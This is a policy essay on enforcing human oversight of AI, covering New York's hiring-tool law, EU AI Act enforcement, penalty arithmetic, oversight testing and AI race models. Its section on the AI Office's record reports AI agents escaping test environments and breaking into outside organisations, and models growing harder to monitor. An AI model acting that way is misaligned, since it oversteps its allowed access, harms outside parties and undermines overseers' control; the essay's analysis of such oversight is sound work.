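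The researchers use the term "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether a silent firm is breaking a law or falls outside it. A firm in null compliance may therefore be obeying the law. The compliance rate cannot be calculated from the 18 audits without knowing how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. If 20 did, the rate would be 90%, but if 200 did, it would be 9%.

The count is also uncertain. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered, so some firms may comply when they don't have to. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, and hiring tools may be more or less common in other kinds of work.

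Some employers probably withhold their audits deliberately. A bias audit reports impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. US employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many and perhaps most tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

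The researchers suggest that lawyers may advise companies that staying silent is less risky than publishing a bad result. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result does not breach it, but publishing one could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination under other laws. The study cannot prove that employers are hiding bad results, although one employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

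Employers may also misunderstand when human involvement exempts them. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, described a loophole for companies that can claim "some human involvement". The city's definition is stricter and covers a tool that outweighs every other factor, even if a human makes the final choice. But the news service's students found several employers assuring applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, which is not enough to exempt them. An employer that mistakenly claims to be exempt can still avoid complying if nobody checks.

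### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had looked at the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. Because the violations are only potential and may involve fewer than 17 companies, they do not show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. They do suggest that the department's checks were weak.

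The department's choice of companies matters more for the question of scope, because all 32 had already published bias audits. The department took them from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. It therefore reviewed only employers that had acted as though the law applied to them, and could not have found one that had wrongly decided its recruiters' role made it exempt.

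To find those employers, the department relied mainly on complaints. It received two about such tools during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The low number was partly due to problems with the complaints system. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer instead. But even a perfect helpline would be of little use to applicants who do not know that software rejected them, and an employer that considers its tool exempt has no duty under this law to tell them.

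Deciding whether a tool is covered also takes some expertise. Mayuga (2025), who then led the department, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination. It had arranged for the city's technology office to help, but Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that it did not consistently use that help when judging whether the law covered a tool.

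The department told the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Null compliance makes this a weak defence, because evidence would be scarce whether or not most employers were complying. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The Comptroller concluded that the law allowed the department to look for violations itself and that it rarely did so, whereas *Null Compliance* had described the law as giving the department no such power.

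### What the city has done since

Samuel Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), given to the City Council that May, lists many enforcement actions against targets including delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144.

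That may change. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a new city strategy on AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws. A November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

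Council Member Julie Won has also proposed an AI oversight office within the department to take complaints and recommend enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, using the existing definition of a covered tool. Inspectors could learn how heavily an employer weighs a score through the interviews and tool demonstrations that the department promised the Comptroller, if the department uses them on employers that claim to be exempt. Better complaint handling would not give inspectors this information.

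### Employers that stopped using the tools

Some employers changed their behaviour even though nobody was enforcing the law. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service in 2024 that people had reported giving up AI in hiring because of the law. Paradox.ai, which sells recruitment software, heard from many worried clients. One of the 26 employers that answered the Cornell researchers' emails said it complied by using automated hiring tools only for jobs outside New York City.

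These accounts do not show how common such decisions were, and lawyers mostly hear from clients already worried about compliance. But the accounts are some evidence that a law with a loose definition can have an effect even when it is not enforced. A company that cannot be sure its recruiters' role makes it exempt may prefer to avoid the question.

An employer that drops its software has, in one sense, restored human control more fully than an override button could, but it is less certain that applicants benefit. Schulman's clients feared that without AI they would consider a less diverse range of candidates, especially in fields such as private equity that have often recruited through personal contacts. The law was meant to help people choose fairer tools, so an employer that abandons a fair tool out of caution defeats its purpose.

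### How other laws treat a token human

European courts have made it harder to avoid the law by saying that a human made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number, while the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the bank might be unable to explain how the score was calculated.

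The ruling moves Article 22 closer to New York's test, because it makes the article's application depend on how much influence the output has. The court did not specify exactly how strong that influence must be. A recruiter who always follows the software's ranking would probably not keep the ranking outside Article 22, but one who departs from it in a fifth of cases might.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what the humans actually did. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and a lower court had accepted its argument that employees reviewed these cases. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. This approach puts pressure on a company to produce evidence of real review, but the drivers had to sue for the court to apply it.

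The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar idea into law with its test of "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act also allows organisations to make most decisions that fail the test if they provide safeguards, such as a chance to contest the decision and obtain human intervention, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data. A British company therefore gains less from adding a token human than it did when the law prohibited most such decisions.

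California's privacy regulations are more specific about what the human must do. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 2027. For human involvement to count, the person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who only clicks "confirm" would fail this test, but one who reads every file and still defers to the software because of automation bias could pass it. An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially helped a human decide, but the state's privacy agency removed that part in 2025.

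Employers have less room to escape laws on discrimination by adding a human. California's employment regulations cover software that merely helps a person make a decision. Cunningham and Witt report that Illinois has prohibited the use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 if it has a discriminatory effect, and that Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 will require notices from October 2027 when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. A score can be a substantial factor without outweighing all the others, so the employer with three equally weighted marks would probably have to tell applicants about its software in Connecticut, though not in New York City.

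Governments also apply scope tests to themselves. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, including testing it before use, monitoring it and training its operators. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security has declined to class some of its tools as high-impact because a person reviews the output. If that person examines each case independently, the department may be right. But an agency that exempts a tool for this reason also avoids the testing and monitoring that could show whether the reviewer makes any difference.

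### The exemption in the EU AI Act

Because the AI Act classes software as high-risk mainly by its use, a tool for ranking job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision. However, Article 6(3) exempts systems in the listed uses that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, a system must do at least one of the following:

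- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improve the result of something a human has already done, such as the wording of a finished report;
- detect patterns or departures from patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment.

Under the Act, an employer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by describing a CV-ranking tool as preparation for a recruiter's decision. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is a form of profiling.

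In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission rejected the broader argument that a human in the process makes a system less risky. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the guidelines classify a system the same way whether or not a person takes part. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission reasons that a human reviewer does not change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it, and that Article 14 already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight removed a system from the high-risk category, a provider could escape the duty to make oversight effective just by saying that someone was overseeing the system.

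The human's role can still matter indirectly. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, notes that it may help determine whether one of the exemption's conditions applies, such as whether a system only improves work that a person has completed. A recruiter who writes an assessment and then has software tidy the language has completed the work first, but one who writes an assessment to match a score from the software has not, even though the finished files might look much the same.

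Under the AI Act, providers first decide whether the exemption applies, which gives them some of the discretion that New York's Local Law 144 gives employers. But a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market, and national authorities can ask to see them. An employer that decides its tool is exempt from Local Law 144 does not have to tell anyone.

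The Commission's interpretation is not yet settled. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, so a provider that relies on a human reviewer to avoid high-risk status would need a good explanation.

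## Detection and sanction: whether regulators can find and punish a breach

A company that accepts that the law covers its system may still decide that real human oversight costs more than breaking the rule. Whether it is right depends on the size of the penalty and how likely a regulator is to notice the breach.

### When a fine is enough

A company that cares only about money complies if real oversight costs less than the expected fine. For that to hold, the yearly chance of a penalty must exceed the yearly cost of oversight divided by the fine.

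A hypothetical lender with a turnover of EUR 400 million uses a high-risk system to score loan applicants. Real oversight would cost it EUR 6 million a year. Its maximum fine under the AI Act is EUR 15 million, since the Act applies the higher of that sum and 3% of turnover (EUR 12 million). Even at the maximum fine, ignoring the rule would cost more than complying only if the chance of a penalty exceeded 40% a year (6/15). At exactly 40%, a lender that ignored the rule would be fined every two and a half years on average, and its savings between fines would be EUR 15 million, equal to the fine.

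For companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. If oversight would cost such a company 1.5% of its turnover, as it would the lender, the chance of being caught and fined must exceed 50% for the expected fine to outweigh that cost, however large the company is.

The calculation leaves out several things that would make the lender more likely to comply. A regulator can fine the lender again if the breach continues, customers may leave, and an authority may order it to stop using the system. If lost business added EUR 20 million to the cost of a penalty, the threshold would fall to 6/35, or about 17%. Many managers also obey the law without making this calculation.

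Other factors left out of the calculation make compliance less likely. Authorities can set fines well below the maximum, and if the usual fine were EUR 5 million, the lender would save money by skipping oversight even if it were certain to be caught. It could also spend EUR 1 million a year on reviewers who approve everything, which would still save it EUR 5 million and make the breach harder to detect.

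The chance of a penalty is the chance that an authority inspects the lender in a given year multiplied by the chance that the inspection reveals the breach. If inspections reveal half of all breaches, an authority would have to inspect 80% of lenders every year for the chance of a penalty to reach 40%. If it inspects 5% of them, that chance is 2.5%, and the lender's expected fine is EUR 375,000, compared with a saving of EUR 6 million.

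### What an inspector can see

An inspector who visits the lender can confirm that it appointed a reviewer, that the reviewer attended a training course and that the software has an override button. Finding out whether the reviewer would have stopped a bad refusal is much harder. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 of the AI Act requires a capability, because a person must be able to override the system, but that regulators can observe only procedure. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, also argues that the capability decays when the system performs well. The knee-scan experiment supports the distinction between procedure and capability. The researchers warned the clinicians about the AI's errors, which an inspector could have confirmed, but the clinicians still accepted many of its wrong diagnoses.

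Inspectors can detect the crudest breaches from records. If reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each file, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, an inspector could conclude without an experiment that they were not reading the files. But a company that expects inspectors to check timings can require its staff to keep each file open for three minutes, whether or not they read it.

Inspectors also depend heavily on what companies write about their own systems. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) report in *AIReg-Bench* that compliance assessors regard technical documentation as the most important evidence. To test how consistently people judge it, they used a language model to write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems, because companies publish almost none of their own. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the AI Act, including Article 14. Three people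 with legal training rated how likely each excerpt was to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

The six raters, some of them law students, had an agreement score of 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One credit-scoring system received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one consistently strict and one consistently lenient, and without them agreement rose to 0.786. Human oversight was not one of the two articles that divided the raters most. Even so, a company contesting a fine could probably find a lawyer who sincerely thinks it complied.

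Language models could make the reading cheaper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost EUR 7,500 per system, so an authority that automated part of the work could check many more companies. But if the lender accurately describes its training course and override button, the authority cannot tell from the documents that the reviewer never uses the button.

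### Two ways to test oversight

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests ranging from a simple checklist to a full experiment. An auditor with a checklist would tick off items taken from Article 14, such as whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, and auditors already use them in other fields, but a company could pass every item while its oversight achieves nothing.

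Adding more items does not solve this. An auditor could ask about the overseer's skills or the longest shift anyone spends watching the system, but Langer and colleagues point out that such a list has no natural end. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check, or whether evidence of a problem should trigger a new one.

In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, stepped in when necessary and chose the right decisions to override. Researchers could also compare designs, for example by giving two groups of overseers different explanations of the same output. Such experiments measure effective control directly, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. A company that updates its software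 or replaces its reviewers may need a new test.

A test also needs many planted errors to measure precisely how often the reviewer catches mistakes. If an inspector plants 20 wrong decisions among the lender's real cases and the reviewer catches eight, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. With 200 planted errors and 80 catches, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%, but the inspector has to invent 200 realistic errors. Reviewers who suspect a test may also take more care than usual.

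Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and running an experiment only when the checklist gives no clear answer. This would save money, but a company with tidy paperwork and an inattentive reviewer would pass the checklist and might never be tested by experiment. Choosing some companies for experiments at random would avoid that problem.

The AI Act sets no pass mark for such a test, so a regulator who measured 40% could not tell from the text alone whether the lender had broken the law. Inspectors might also disagree about which refusals the reviewer should have reversed, because researchers define fairness in several ways that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choices afterwards as the best available. This vagueness may deter small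 businesses from using AI at all, because they cannot tell what would satisfy an inspector.

### Who enforces the AI Act

National market surveillance authorities will police most high-risk systems, including the lender's system once the oversight duties apply to it in December 2027. The Hellenic Copyright Organization, summarising a Commission press release, notes that effective enforcement will depend on member states designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources. The GDPR is a discouraging precedent. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that fragmentation among 27 national data protection authorities has slowed GDPR enforcement, and that critics have called some of them inconsistent and under-resourced.

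The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office. These rules have no equivalent of Article 14, but they require providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the risk of people losing control of a model. The AI Office can therefore question a developer about how it contains its models, but it cannot use these powers against a lender whose reviewer approves everything.

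Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a provider;
- evaluate a model, with access to its source code and help from independent experts, if the information is insufficient or the office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk;
- require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
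- fine a provider, with the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk rules.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed EUR 9 billion. A provider can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter without a fine, much as it does in competition cases. Some older models don't have to comply yet. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

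The office is small for this job. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

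But the office has far fewer companies to watch than a national authority. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A few dozen officials can question each of them every year, so the chance of scrutiny could approach 100%. An authority responsible for every employer and lender that uses a high-risk system will not get close to that. The AI Office's main difficulty is therefore detecting a breach when it scrutinises a company, while national authorities will struggle both to scrutinise enough companies and to detect breaches when they do.

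The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Such talks can fix a problem faster than a legal dispute would, and companies may speak more freely in them. However, the public cannot see what a company promised or whether it kept its word, and a company that expects only a conversation has less reason to spend money on compliance in advance.

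### The AI Office's record since August 2026

The first cases occurred before the regulators' powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during security tests. According to Foo (2026), Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public.

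The office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent providers what it called a "Simple request for information". Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

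Much of this first round concerned copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they follow the EU's copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had not sent these questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission sends another, and can fine the company if it fails to answer that one.

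The Commission's public statements became sharper in September. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a test.

By mid-October the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their incidents. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming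 harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the office had not publicly announced an evaluation, an order to change a model or a fine.

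Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and the law may not cover these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research activities and both companies' models escaped during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) both report doubts about how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the office could be unable to punish anyone even if it has ample evidence of what happened.

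The incidents also show that detection depends heavily on the companies. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, so the early warnings to the Commission are partly a success for the law. But in an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, including those about computing power and test results. Punishing a company for something it reported itself may also lead its competitors to report less. The Commission could reduce that risk by fining companies more for concealing an incident than for the incident itself.

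The new powers have at least ended the Commission's reliance on goodwill. Earlier in 2026, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* described OpenAI offering access while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation.

### Civil liability as a second route

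People harmed by an AI system can sue, and the prospect of paying damages makes neglecting oversight more expensive. Suppose the lender also faced a 10% chance each year of paying EUR 20 million in damages. Its expected loss from lawsuits would be EUR 2 million a year, so the chance of a fine would have to exceed about 27% (4/15), instead of 40%, to make neglect unprofitable.

Claimants have difficulty proving their case because the company holds the logs and design documents. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have changed court procedure to make proof easier, but the Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025. Bauer notes that no successor is planned. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It gives claimants a right to disclosure of evidence. It also allows courts to presume that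 a product was defective or that it caused the harm, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

If an automated insulin pump gives a patient the wrong dose and its stop button does not work, the patient could ask the court to order the manufacturer to hand over its test results. The directive also lets a court presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of Article 14 might help the patient win.

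The directive offers much less to the people in most of the examples so far. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but a person cannot claim for discrimination or purely financial loss alone. Someone wrongly refused a loan, or the applicant in 212th place, would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, where proof may be harder. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so it puts little pressure on an employer whose recruiter never looks at the rejections.

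Bauer considers whether contracts could substitute for the high-risk rules until those rules apply. A provider could promise to pay its client if its human backup fails, which would be expensive for a provider with no real backup. But the client collects only when it can prove the failure. If the client can prove half of all failures, it needs a promise of EUR 200,000 to cover a loss of EUR 100,000 on average. In general, the payment must be at least v/θ, where v is the loss and θ is the chance of proving the failure.

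Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that far exceeds the actual loss. In Bauer's model, the United States and Austria limit such payments to amounts too close to the loss for the promise to work. English courts can allow more if the client has a legitimate interest to protect, but Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human backup as such an interest. Bauer based the model's values on legal sources, not estimates from real contracts, so the model shows how this route could fail but not how often it would.

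### Whether enforcement works before the first fine

The calculation at the start of this section assumes that a company reacts only to penalties. Christoph argues that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, changed companies' behaviour before any penalty was imposed. Its duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. Within months the European Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, and it later did the same with TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph writes that platforms which might have treated the law as a formality adjusted once they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings.

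An investigation harms a company even if it ends without a fine, because it takes up managers' time, reveals internal documents and worries investors. A company is also much more likely to face questions than a penalty. If formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic open this winter, the AI Office will have moved about as quickly as the Commission did against X.

However, Christoph does not measure how much the platforms changed, or separate the effect of the proceedings from that of public criticism. Christoph also points out that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience with competition law. The argument is strongest for the developers of the most advanced models, which are few and can expect regular questions from regulators in Brussels. It is weaker for a lender that may go many years without an inspection and could answer a request for information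 by describing its reviewers' training without changing how they work.

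## Competition between firms: whether rivalry wears down human control

The lender deciding whether to pay for oversight compared its cost with a possible fine, without considering competitors. If another lender approves loans within a minute because nobody reviews them, the first lender loses customers on top of paying its reviewers. It might then drop a review it would otherwise have kept, even though the law and the chance of a fine haven't changed.

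### The argument and its premises

The argument that competition erodes human control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human control costs time or performance.
2. Customers and investors reward speed.
3. No firm can afford to bear the cost alone.
4. Human control will therefore shrink unless a rule binds every competitor.

Some human checks save a company more money than they cost. Suppose the reviewers' time costs EUR 50,000 and each error costs the company EUR 300. In the hypothetical system that gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, reviewing every case removes a net ten errors, worth EUR 3,000. Spending the same hours on the 2,000 least certain cases removes 208 errors, worth EUR 62,400. A company that cares only about money would keep the second kind of review whatever its rivals did. This holds only if the company pays for its own errors. When hiring software wrongly rejects an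 applicant, most of the loss falls on the applicant, and the employer may never find out about the error.

Customers sometimes prefer reliability to speed or a low price. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Klarna's customers could tell when the service got worse, but a loan applicant can't see whether the lender's reviewer reads the file, so lenders have little reason to compete on careful review.

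Whether a firm acting alone can afford to maintain human control depends on its profits and the kind of control. Anthropic (2026) reports that it introduced safeguards on its own, and at reasonable cost, against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It also expects that the strongest safeguards may be impossible without collective action. Competition therefore seems to leave firms able to adopt some measures alone, though it could plausibly prevent them from adopting others.

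### Two firms and a penalty

A simple table shows how two firms can both abandon review even though both would prefer to keep it. The first number in each cell is what the firm earns, and the second is what its rival earns.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps human review, the firm earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 2 by dropping it too and only 1 by keeping it. The firm therefore earns more by dropping review, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop it and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

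Now suppose the law adds an expected penalty of 1.5 for dropping review. A firm that drops review while its rival keeps it now earns 2.5, less than the 3 it would earn by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 0.5 by doing the same and 1 by keeping it. Keeping review is therefore better in both cases, as it is under any expected penalty above 1. A fine of 10 is enough only if the chance of paying it is above 10%. With the penalty in place, both firms keep review, earn 3 each and never pay the penalty, so a rule that binds both leaves them richer.

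If the rival is beyond the law's reach, it will still drop review. The regulated firm does best to keep review, which earns it 1 instead of 0.5, but that is a third of what it would earn if the law also bound its rival, and the rival earns 4. If customers gradually move to the rival, the share of decisions that anyone reviews will fall even though nobody has broken the law. The regulated firm also has a strong reason to lobby for a weaker or later rule. A law can limit this problem by covering everyone who sells into a market, wherever they are based, as the EU's AI Act does.

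The numbers are invented, and some other numbers would remove the dilemma. For example, if a firm that dropped review lost clients worth 1.5, the effect would be the same as that of the penalty.

Firms that compete for years may also keep review without a law requiring it. Suppose each firm keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that drops review first gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). It does better to keep review if it values money earned next year at more than half as much as the same amount earned this year. But this works only if each firm can see whether the other has dropped review. A firm that drops it secretly can keep earning 4.

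Firms could agree openly to keep safeguards and let outsiders check, but competition law may restrict such agreements. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that some forms of this coordination are legally challenging and would need government support.

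### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

In the best-known model of this problem, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines how likely a disaster is.

The model has five main variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking.
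- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.
- Δ is the leading team's advantage in capability over the runner-up.

The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice.

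If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1. Adding a team lowers every team's safety level. Cutting safety makes a team's own victory more dangerous, which matters to the team only if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so this danger matters less to its choice, while a small increase in speed still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

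If all teams know each other's capabilities, the runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level s only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety to s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1, before the runner-up would rather overtake it. Δ/e falls as the capability gap Δ narrows, so the leader in a closer race has less room to raise its safety.

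Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following average chances of disaster when e = 1:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 5 | 0% | 19% |
| 5 teams, μ = 5 | 0% | 39% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, while less enmity and a larger role for skill make it safer. With two teams and μ = 1, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 50% to zero when no team knows any capability, including its own, and from 67% to 42% when every team knows them all. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information increases the danger. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead has a reason to take more risk, whereas a team that knows nothing can hope it is far ahead.

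This does not imply that companies should keep their safeguards secret, because the information in the model is about capability, and firms that want to check on each other need information about safety.

The model assumes that there is a single race with a single winner and that safety always slows a team down. It has no regulators, fines or customers. These assumptions are a poor fit for the hiring software market, where many vendors can make money at once and one vendor's mistake does not end the race. They fit the developers of the most advanced AI systems better, but a company that comes second can still earn billions, and a system that its developer cannot control may be hard to sell.

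Later work differs on how general the problem is. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models a race over many rounds, in which developers who skip safety move faster but risk a setback or getting caught. If someone can dominate the field soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, and society is worse off. But developers' interests conflict with society's only under some combinations of risk and timing. In some long races, society would gain from more risk-taking, so a strict rule for every case could do harm. These results challenge the conclusion that a rule must always bind everyone, but they are less reassuring about a race that its participants expect to end within a few years.

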